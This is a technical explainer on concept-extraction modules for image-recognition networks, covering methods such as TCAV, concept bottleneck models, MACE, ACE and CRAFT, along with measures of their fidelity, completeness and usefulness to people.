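# Concept-extraction modules for image-recognition networks

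## What image networks compute and what counts as a concept

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a picture's pixels and returns a score for each category in a fixed list, such as "barn swallow" or "fire engine". Nobody writes its rules by hand; training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. The resulting program is usually accurate but very hard to understand. A concept-extraction module is a small add-on that converts the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer into a short list of visual properties, such as "striped texture" or "curved beak", that nobody supplied in advance.

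Such a list is useful in practice because a network can classify an image correctly for bad reasons. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, examined a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They found internal units that respond to a watermark and raise the score for "safe", the steel box. Accuracy figures would not reveal this, but a list of concepts might. The module also has to be fitted or trained, though, so even a clear concept on the list may come from the module rather than the network.

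### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a photograph of a bird that is 224 pixels on each side is a grid of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The numbers that a layer outputs for a given picture are its activations.

A convolutional network slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results, so the output is large wherever the local pattern resembles the filter. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a feature map, or channel. Later filters work on the maps that earlier ones produced, so they cover more of the photograph and respond to more complicated patterns. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, shrinks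 the grid as it goes. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses ResNet-50, reports that the last block outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 numbers, so our bird is now represented by 49 cells with 2,048 numbers in each.

The network then pools each feature map by averaging its 49 cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph and discards most of the information about where anything was. A final linear classifier computes each category's score by multiplying those numbers by that category's weights and adding the results. Everything before the classifier is called the backbone.

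*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which starts differently, by cutting the photograph into squares called patches. An image of H × W pixels has N = HW/P² patches of side P, so our bird photograph has 196 patches of side 16. The network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 of them in the base version), adds a code for the patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then goes through twelve layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, and a small sub-network then processes each vector separately. The final classifier takes only the class token as input.

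A cell in a convolutional network depends mostly on the pixels around its own position. In a transformer, the patches mix from the first layer on, so by layer twelve the vector at the position of a bird's beak may carry information about the tail. This mixing can make it harder to locate a concept in the image. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) points out that nearly all methods for extracting concepts from parts of an image had relied on the closer match between cells and image positions in convolutional networks.

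### What a heatmap leaves out

A common way to explain a prediction is to colour the photograph by how much each region contributed to it. The result is a heatmap, or saliency map. For a network that ends in average pooling and a linear classifier, one version follows directly from the arithmetic. Write A_k for the k-th feature map and w_k for the weight that connects it to the category in question. Leaving aside a constant, the score is

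$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{49} \sum_{\text{cells}} A_k(\text{cell}) \right) = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{\text{cells}} \left( \sum_k w_k A_k(\text{cell}) \right)$$

The bracket on the right is the contribution of one cell. Colouring the 49 contributions and enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a class activation map. Grad-CAM, the popular generalisation, replaces the weights with gradients (how fast the score would rise if a feature map's values rose), which makes it usable on other architectures. Its meaning is less settled on transformers. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, found that they differ in what the map measures and often omit the details needed to determine what that is.

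The formula also shows what a heatmap leaves out. The bracket adds up 2,048 channels to get a single number per cell, so the heatmap can't show which channels were responsible. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heatmap marks the head, in particular the black eye and a red stripe, but it would look the same whether the network relied on colour, shape or both. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Their concept method traced the error to two concepts that a heatmap could not have identified: "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people tend to wear when they shovel snow.

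People do badly when they try to infer from a heatmap what a network relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested the networks without the captions to learn whether each had relied on the picture or the words. Fifty people used heatmaps to rate how important the picture and the caption had been. They reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment used only two kinds of heatmap, neither of them Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did somewhat better in a study by Achtibat and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a black border around an image had influenced a prediction. This is a fairly easy test for heatmaps because it mostly depends on location. With Grad-CAM, participants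 recognised the border's influence in 74.9% of cases when there was one, but correctly ruled it out in only 52.6% of the other cases. With the researchers' own concept-based explanations, the figures were 89.1% and 72.6%.

### Concepts as directions

Definitions of "concept" vary in the literature. In this report, a concept is a visual property or part that recurs across images and that the network's activations respond to consistently. To find one, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a particular mixture of channels. Looking at a single channel would be simpler, but single channels often respond to several unrelated things, and networks tend to spread information over many channels.

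Three numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose each cell held only three activations, and that "curved beak" corresponded to the direction v = (0.8, 0, 0.6), a mixture of the first and third channels. The module scores a cell with activations a by the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds:

- a cell over the beak, a = (2, 0.5, 1): 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2
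- a cell over some leaves, a = (0, 3, 0.5): 0 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The leaves produce a stronger activation overall, but it is poorly aligned with the concept direction v. Using the first channel alone is the special case v = (1, 0, 0). Because the dot product is linear, the average of the 49 cell scores equals the score of the average-pooled activations, so one direction gives both a map of the concept and an overall score for the image.

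The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent concepts as directions. Its strong form, that every concept is a direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and closeness to cluster centres describes how the vision model DINOv2 represents handwritten digits better than directions do. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, has a lot of support and is nearly impossible to refute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation, which seems about right. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) stresses that a classifier may separate images with a concept from images without it even when no single consistent direction adds the concept to an arbitrary image. A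 module that looks for directions will return them even when the network does not represent the concept as a direction.

### Supplied and discovered concepts

Concepts can be supplied or discovered. People, or a language model, list supplied concepts beforehand. Discovered concepts come from the activations, or from training without concept labels, and somebody works out afterwards what they are. The two best-known early methods used supplied concepts.

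Kim and colleagues called theirs TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. The user picks a concept, "striped" for instance, and collects example images; thirty sufficed in one of their tests. The network processes these and a set of random images, and a linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart at some chosen layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept direction v. TCAV then takes each image of a category, zebras say, and computes how the zebra score h would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v:

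$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. The dot product a · v measures how much stripe is present, while S measures whether more stripe would raise the network's zebra output. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and, more worryingly, "female" for aprons.

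TCAV tests only the concepts that people choose. If a network recognises safes by a watermark and nobody thinks to test for watermarks, TCAV won't reveal it. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method, left finding concepts automatically to future work. A concept vector also picks up whatever the example images have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that a vector can also encode where the concept appeared in the example images.

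*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that is built to predict a list of concept scores and then predict the category from those scores alone. A user can therefore correct a score and see how the prediction changes. Training requires images labelled with both concepts and categories. The bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network.

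So the bottleneck model lost little accuracy. But it can't show how the ordinary network identified species, because it is a different network, trained to have birders' concepts. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to read the 112 attributes off the ordinary network, they got 9.3% wrong, compared with 3.1% in the bottleneck. The ordinary network was better at identifying species even though it represented the attributes less accurately, at least in linear form, which suggests that it was partly relying on something else.

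Even in the bottleneck, a unit trained on a concept's label may not detect that concept. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network can predict such labels by recognising the crow. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments in which bottleneck models kept predicting a concept after researchers had masked the part of the image that contained it. It also discusses leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the class that is not part of what the concepts mean.

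A wrong list of concepts can also make a network's representation look worse than it is. The survey by Lee, Canby and colleagues describes an attempt to read the board from the activations of a network trained on games of Othello. Classifiers for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Anyone who had tested only the colours would have wrongly concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

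Discovering concepts also avoids expensive labelling and the odder entries in automatically generated concept lists. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, mention "spicy" and "loud", which no camera can record. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Discovery gives researchers less control, though, because the concepts come without names and some may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

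### CLIP

Many attempts to supply those names use CLIP, a model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. This places images and texts in a shared space, so you can classify a photograph by embedding the phrases "a barn swallow" and "a crow" and seeing which lies closer to it. Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP is attractive for concept work because it can turn any phrase into a direction without the need to collect example images.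 But that direction is in CLIP's space, so explaining a different network requires a mapping between the two models' spaces, and CLIP's own biases can then affect the explanation.

### Three questions to ask of any module

To check whether a module's account matches the network, researchers usually measure fidelity, which is how closely predictions made from the module's concepts reproduce the network's original predictions. *FACE* (2025) sets a stricter standard called faithfulness, which is agreement with the model's actual decision process. A module can have high fidelity without being faithful, because two programs can give the same answers through different computations.

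Asking people whether they understand the concepts isn't enough to find out if they do. Participants in the border study rated the concept-based explanations the least clear but performed best with them. They were most confident with Integrated Gradients, a pixel-by-pixel heatmap, but performed at about chance level with it.

A network may not use a concept even if it is readable in the activations. For example, the final classifier may give a beak direction no weight. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) notes that a linear classifier's success at reading a concept off the activations doesn't establish that the task depends on that concept, and that changing the activations is the stronger test. Achtibat and colleagues tested the watermark this way by setting the 20 most relevant filters to zero, one after another, and recording the network's confidence. The watermark had helped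 the network recognise the safe, but the network could recognise it without the watermark.

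## Where a module connects to a network

Every layer of a network produces activations, so a concept module can connect almost anywhere. The connection point affects which concepts the module can find and whether it can locate them in the image. How the module's output is used matters at least as much, because some modules only read activations, while others feed their output back into the network or replace its final step.

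### Connection points

In ResNet-50, a module usually connects at the end of the backbone, either before or after the average pooling. Before pooling, it can score each cell of the 7 × 7 × 2,048 grid separately, which gives a rough map of where each concept appears. After pooling, only the 2,048 averages are left, so the module can't locate anything. But the final classifier uses these same averages, which makes it easy to calculate what a concept direction adds to each category's score.

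The map before pooling locates concepts less precisely than its grid suggests. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of VGG-16, an older convolutional network whose last grid is 7 × 7 × 512. Each of its 49 cells depends on a square of 164 × 164 pixels, which is more than half the area of a 224 × 224 image. A cell that scores highly for "beak" may therefore be responding to something well away from the beak.

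ViT-B/16, the base vision transformer, has twelve layers. A module can connect after any of them, either to the 196 patch vectors or to the class token. Each of these vectors has 768 numbers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) connects modules to the class token of a larger CLIP transformer after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, or to the output of CLIP's last projection. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the patch vectors from layer 11 of twelve-layer transformers.

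The class token is easier to rebuild from a few concepts than patches are. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a sparse autoencoder trained on the class token captured 99.3% of the variance, compared with 94.7% for one trained on patches. Patches can show where a concept appears in the image, but not always reliably. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) separates features that encode local information from features that capture the wider image, and both kinds occur in CLIP.

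### Early and late layers

According to research reviewed in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), early layers keep photographic detail. Deeper layers keep content that changes less when the object moves or the lighting changes, and a linear classifier can separate the categories more easily there. A module on an early layer will mostly find colours and textures, while one on a late layer is more likely to find heads and wheels.

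There is no agreed rule for choosing a layer. Yeh and colleagues start at the layer closest to the prediction and move back until the user is happy with the concepts, so the choice depends largely on the user's judgment. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, choose a layer separately for each concept. They have labels for some concepts, so they train a small classifier for each concept at every layer and keep the one with the lowest error. This isn't possible for discovered concepts, which have no labels to measure error against.

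The class token is a poor place to look for concepts in early layers. The autoencoders in *Sparse but Not Simpler* had 24,576 dictionary entries, but after block 3 only about 17 of them (0.07%) were ever active. An average of 16 active entries per image rebuilt the token almost perfectly, so nearly the same entries were active for every image. This suggests that the class token did not yet hold much information about the image. After block 11, about 3,500 entries were in use. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar change in CLIP around layers 6 and 7. Patch vectors, by contrast, had 300 to 700 active features each.

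### Three wirings

Suppose we cut the network at the connection point. The first part turns an image into activations a, and the second part, h, turns a into category scores, so the network's answer is h(a). The module computes concept scores c(a). There are three ways to wire it in:

- **A side branch** only reads. The answer is still h(a).
- **A swapped-in reconstruction** uses a decoder g to turn the concept scores back into activations, which continue through the rest of the network. The answer is h(g(c(a))).
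- **A bottleneck** discards h and trains a new classifier q on the concept scores. The answer is q(c(a)).

A side branch can't reduce the network's accuracy, and the network doesn't have to be running while the branch is trained. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* describes saving the patch activations to disk, then training the autoencoder on 100 million of them. But the network's answer does not pass through the concepts, so this connection provides no evidence that the network uses them.

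Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained sparse modules on two CLIP transformers to predict the output of each layer's MLP, a small sub-network, from features computed at that layer and the ones before it. They then replaced the real outputs with the predictions. The modules typically explained 89–95% of the variance, averaged over layers. In one transformer, the figure was at least 96% for the first and last layers and fell to about 86% around layers 7 to 9.

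Those errors can add up, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Classification accuracy held up, and in some cases improved, when the researchers replaced later layers or only the class token's MLP outputs. A replacement that is more accurate than the original must give different answers on some images, so it is a slightly different network.

With a bottleneck, the answer always depends on the concept scores. De Santis and colleagues use a bottleneck in their model. But q isn't the original network's classifier, so this guarantee applies to a partly new network. A side branch keeps the original network but doesn't prove that it uses the concepts.

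### XNN, an early explanation network

Zhongang Qi, Saeed Khorram and Fuxin Li introduced the explanation network (XNN) in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017). XNN is a side branch that attaches to one layer of a network and compresses that layer's activations into a few numbers, which serve as the concepts. A weighted sum of the concepts has to reproduce the network's score for a category. Because the target is that score rather than the correct label, XNN should copy the network's mistakes too.

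Reproducing the score is not enough, because a single "concept" equal to the score would do so perfectly and explain nothing. Qi, Khorram and Li therefore also required the concepts to rebuild the layer's activations. A few concepts can't rebuild thousands of activations, so the training penalises the logarithm of each activation's error. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the module can lower the penalty by rebuilding some activations well and leaving large errors in the rest. A third term penalises similarity between concepts.

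Like XNN, many later modules imitate the network's output, keep some tie to its activations and discourage duplicates. XNN's weakness is also common. A flexible enough module can learn to reproduce the output through a computation different from the network's.

### MACE, which returns its concepts to the network

Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, in *MACE*, a paper from 2020, tried to close that gap by sending the concepts back through part of the original network. MACE connects between the last convolutional grid and the first dense layer (a layer in which every output depends on every input). In the main experiment, the network was a VGG-16 fine-tuned on ten animal classes with about 400 images each, and MACE learned ten concepts per class. It has four parts:

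1. **The map generator** takes a weighted sum of the channels at each cell and sets negative results to zero. The result is one small map per concept, which the researchers enlarge to show where the concept is.
2. **The embedding generator** turns each map into 32 numbers that should not depend on the concept's position. Training pulls together the numbers for one concept in different images of a class, and pushes apart the numbers for different concepts.
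3. **The relevance estimator** gives each concept a positive or negative relevance. It adds these up for a class and squashes the total to between 0 and 1. Training fits the result to the network's probability for that class. If a fox's muzzle had a relevance of 2.0, its ears 1.5 and the background −0.5, the total would be 3.0 and the probability about 0.95.
4. **The output generator** uses all the embeddings to rebuild the output of the network's first dense layer. The rebuilt output goes through the remaining dense layers, and training penalises any difference between the resulting prediction and the original one.

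The loop in step 4 is the most interesting part of the design, but it proves less than it seems to. Ten classes with ten concepts each, at 32 numbers per concept, make 3,200 numbers, which is plenty of room for information unrelated to muzzles or ears. The relevance scores also come from the separate small classifier in step 3, so they don't measure what each concept contributes through the network's own layers.

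To test MACE, Kumar and colleagues removed all the highlighted regions from an image and measured how far the class probability fell. It fell further than with heatmap methods or random combinations of channels at every threshold they tried. The evidence is only moderately strong, because equal thresholds don't guarantee equal areas, and removing more of the image tends to lower the probability more. Removing only the ears barely changed the prediction, which the researchers attribute to the other concepts compensating. In a survey, MACE's explanations got 48.29% of 410 votes for the most helpful, followed by excitation backpropagation, a heatmap method, with 40.73%.

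Asking for ten concepts per class also produced some that weren't useful. Kumar and colleagues deleted concepts that, for example, had positive relevance for more than half of the test images or covered nearly the whole picture. On ten classes of scenes from the Places365 dataset, this left only two or three concepts per class. They suggest the network needed few concepts because the scenes were so different. They may be right, but the original ten was a setting of the module rather than something found in the network.

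### Frozen backbones and joint training

XNN and MACE both leave the network frozen. This suits a network that is already in use, and Kumar and colleagues name the need for retraining as an obstacle to explaining deployed models. Freezing the network also reduces the compute needed for training. Yeh and colleagues, for example, train only the concept directions and a two-layer decoder.

The alternative is to train the backbone and the module together, as many modules that learn concepts alongside the task do, including BotCL and Bi-ICE. Joint training can adjust the backbone's activations until they separate neatly into concepts. Yeh and colleagues suggest it as a way to build networks that are interpretable from the start. But when the goal is to explain an existing network, joint training changes that network. Clearer concepts afterward might mean that the module has improved or that the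 backbone has become easier to describe.

Freezing the backbone ensures that a bottleneck's concepts come from activations the original network computes, but the bottleneck still has a new classifier, so the full model differs from the original network.

### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is **agreement**, the share of images for which the module's concepts lead to the same category as the original network. Kazhdan and colleagues measured it for models that predict concepts from a network's activations and then predict the category from those concepts. Agreement was 100% and 99.3% on two tasks with simple drawn shapes, and 74.4% on the bird photographs from the concept bottleneck experiments. They concluded that the bird network relied on information outside the 112 labelled concepts.

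Their results also show that agreement can be weak evidence that a model explains a network. They compared the same bird network with Koh and colleagues' bottleneck model, which was not built to imitate it. The two agreed on 77.5% of the images, a higher rate than for the model built to explain the network. The bird network was right on 82.7% of the images and the bottleneck model on 75.7%, so both must have been right, and therefore agreed, on at least 58%. Agreement on the images that the network gets wrong would be more informative.

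**Completeness** measures how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. Yeh and colleagues turn the scores back into activations with a trained decoder, pass these through the rest of the original network and calculate

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

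One network classified 50 kinds of animals with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 2%. If the concepts gave 80%, completeness, the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting the 2% from each, would be 0.78/0.88, or about 0.89. Using the rest of the original network has an advantage over training a new classifier, because the decoder has to produce activations that the original network can use.

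Completeness applies to a set of concepts, and a single missing concept can make the set fail. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network whose answer depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even, out of m independent yes-or-no concepts. A set containing all m concepts has completeness 1, but leaving out any one reduces completeness to 0, because you can then only guess the network's answer.

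The measure has two weaknesses. It compares accuracies, so concepts could score 1 while leading to different mistakes from the network's. The decoder also receives each concept's score in every region, which is 490 numbers for ten concepts on a 7 × 7 grid, so some of the success may come from the arrangement of the scores rather than from what the concepts mean.

**Recovered loss** is common for sparse autoencoders. The loss here is cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct category a high probability. Researchers compute it three times, with the original activations, with the module's rebuilt activations and with all the activations set to zero:

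$$\text{recovered loss} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

With invented losses of 1.0 for the original, 1.2 for the rebuilt and 6.9 for the zeroed activations, this gives 1 − 0.2/5.9, or about 0.97. (A loss of 6.9 is what you get by spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 categories.)

The loss has risen by a fifth despite the score of 0.97. The score is high mainly because zeroing the activations increases the loss so much. If the zeroed loss were 3.0, the same rise would give a score of only 0.90, so I would be wary of comparing recovered losses between networks.

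De Santis and colleagues report recovered losses of 97.74% on ImageNet, 99.58% on skin lesions and 89.49% on birds. On birds, recovered accuracy was much higher than recovered loss, at 98.39%. With the rebuilt activations, the network probably still ranked the right species first on most images but gave it a lower probability, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### Readable concepts and used concepts

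All three measures concern the answer, but another approach looks for particular concepts at every layer. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this called BAGEL. It uses a supplied set of concepts, with labels from the dataset or from CLIP. BAGEL averages each feature map to a single number and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether a concept is present. It then averages the probe's probabilities over all images of a class and compares the result with how often the concept occurs in that class.

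Colours and textures showed up mainly in early layers and object parts in deeper ones. BAGEL also flags concepts that seem more strongly tied to a class in the network than in the data. In a ResNet-50 that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, it flagged "brown" and "forest".

Some of these flags may come from the probes. Chorna and colleagues weight the training examples so that images with and without a concept count equally, a sensible way to handle rare concepts. But a probe that found no information about a concept would then give every image a probability of about 0.5, which is also BAGEL's default threshold for linking a concept to a class. A rare concept could therefore look like a bias of the network even if the network doesn't represent it.

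Even a highly accurate probe shows only that a concept can be read from the network's activations. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments in which probes accurately recovered concepts irrelevant to the task, and others in which removing a property from the activations often left the predictions unchanged. A probe's accuracy also depends on its capacity, as *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* points out, and a low score may mean only that the probe was too simple, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

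Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show the difference very clearly in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. They used probes to read the count at each layer. They also took two images with different counts and copied activations from one into the other, to see whether the answer changed:

| Where | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying change the answer? |
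|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The result for the final-layer patches makes sense because the classifier takes only the class token, and by the final layer the patches have little or no chance to influence that token, however clearly they encode the count. Huang and Chang suggest that what they copied into the class token in the middle layers gets overwritten because later layers still write to it. They call this explanation preliminary. The experiment used one network and artificial images, but the pattern held across 20 pairs.

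A module connected to the last layer's patches can find clear, well-located concepts that can no longer affect the network's answer. At the middle-layer patches, a module that looks for cleanly readable concepts could miss information that the network uses in the next layers.

### "Works with any network"

Developers often describe their modules as model-agnostic. All of the designs above need access to internal activations, so none would work on an online service that returns only a label. Beyond that, their requirements differ:

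| Design | Gradients through the network during training? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, by Chorna and colleagues | No | Concept labels, or CLIP to produce them |
| CME, by Kazhdan and colleagues | No | Some concept labels |
| XNN | No | The network's scores |
| MACE, by Kumar and colleagues | Yes, through the dense layers | A convolutional grid |
| Completeness, by Yeh and colleagues | Yes, through the later layers | A spatial grid only if concepts are to have locations |
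| Transcoders, by Chatzoudis and colleagues | No | A transformer's MLP inputs and outputs |

MACE stands for Model Agnostic Concept Extractor, but it applies to convolutional networks. It draws its maps without gradients, as Kumar and colleagues stress, but training it requires the weights of the network's dense layers because the loop in step 4 sends error signals back through them. The loop also does less on a standard ResNet-50, where the only dense layer is the final classifier, so the rebuilt output has no further layers to pass through.

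DN-CBM is a bottleneck that extracts concepts from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder and names each one by finding the nearest text vector. It has the strictest requirement, since De Santis and colleagues note that it works only with a CLIP backbone. Their own method accepts other backbones, but it uses spatial feature maps to highlight each concept before a multimodal language model names it.

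## Finding concepts by clustering and factorising activations

One way to discover concepts in a frozen network is to collect its activations for thousands of image fragments and look for recurring patterns. Clustering sorts the fragments into groups and treats each group as a concept, while factorisation describes each fragment as a mixture of several concepts. Most of these methods handle one image category at a time. For example, running one on images of police vans might return tyres, logos and asphalt as concepts.

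### ACE

TCAV requires somebody to think of each concept and collect examples of it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, automated both steps with a method called ACE. They applied it to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each category, ACE works as follows:

1. Cut 50 images of the category into segments, at three levels of detail: 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Large segments tend to contain objects or parts, and small ones textures.
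2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill the empty area around it with grey, and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Group the activations with k-means, which places 25 centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one and moves the centres until the groups settle. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and discard groups that have few members or come from only a few images.
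4. Use the segments in each remaining group as the example images for TCAV, which estimates how often more of that concept would raise the category's score.

For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. They also pasted segments of each category's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. In 20 of the 100 categories they studied, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages, so it apparently didn't need the parts to be arranged correctly.

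People found ACE's groups coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd image out of six 99% of the time when the other five came from an ACE concept, and 97% of the time when the other five came from a human-labelled concept. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

ACE sometimes returns apparent duplicates. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or the clustering had split one concept into three. Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT partly in response to ACE, object that each segment can belong to only one group, that the grey filling may bias the activations, and that removing outliers loses information. Of the 7,250 segments that fifty images yield, at most 1,000 (25 groups of 40) remain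 after step 3.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Factorisation removes the restriction to one group per fragment. Put the activations of n fragments into a table A, with one row per fragment and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates A as the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how strongly one fragment contains each concept. NMF finds the U and W, with no negative entries, that minimise the squared difference between A and UW.

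Suppose three fragments have the activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 5). Two concepts are enough to rebuild them exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&3\\2&3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\\2&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first fragment contains only the concept (1, 0, 1), with strength 2. The second contains only (0, 1, 1), with strength 3. The third contains both, with strengths 2 and 3, so its activations are the sum of the other two rows. With two clusters, k-means would group the third fragment with the second, which is closer to it than the first, and the explanation would omit the concept (1, 0, 1) from the third fragment.

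Because the factorisation uses no negative values, concepts can only add to one another. A fragment can be described as wheel plus asphalt, but never as wheel minus sky, which makes the result easier to read. The method suits the many convolutional networks whose activations are never negative, but not networks with negative activations, such as EfficientNet.

The strengths in U don't measure a concept's importance. If you double a concept direction and halve its strengths, the product UW stays the same. The network may also not use a concept at all, so these methods need a separate step to find out which concepts matter.

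### CRAFT

CRAFT starts from the images that the network assigns to a category, whatever their true labels, so the concepts can also account for the network's mistakes. It cuts the images into square crops, enlarges them to the input size and averages each activation channel over the crop. NMF then produces the concept directions W. To find the concepts in a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and computes the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the image's activations. Square crops need no grey filling. Fel and colleagues also argue that crops resemble the images modern networks are trained on, because developers often use crops to vary the training images.

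A concept from a late layer may be hard to interpret because the network has already merged several things that indicate the same category. CRAFT can split such a concept into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. The user decides which concepts to split, so this step depends on what that person finds confusing.

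To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them through the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and records how much the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

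The numerator is the output's average variation when only concept i's multiplier M_i changes. If the output were 4M₁ + M₂, the indices would be 16/17 and 1/17, or about 0.94 and 0.06. If it were M₁ × M₂, each index would be 4/7, and they would sum to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the concepts.

TCAV scores rely on gradients, which are often noisy. Fel and colleagues compared them with Sobol indices on more than 100,000 images by removing concepts in the order of importance given by each measure. The class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. But a Sobol index has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

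CRAFT can also produce a separate heatmap for each concept, showing where it appears in an image. Heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM require calculating how a small change in the activations would change a concept's strength. CRAFT finds these strengths by solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. It instead differentiates the conditions that any solution must satisfy, a technique called implicit differentiation.

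### Does CRAFT help people?

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied some images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then guessed what the network would predict for new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had no explanations, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
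|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
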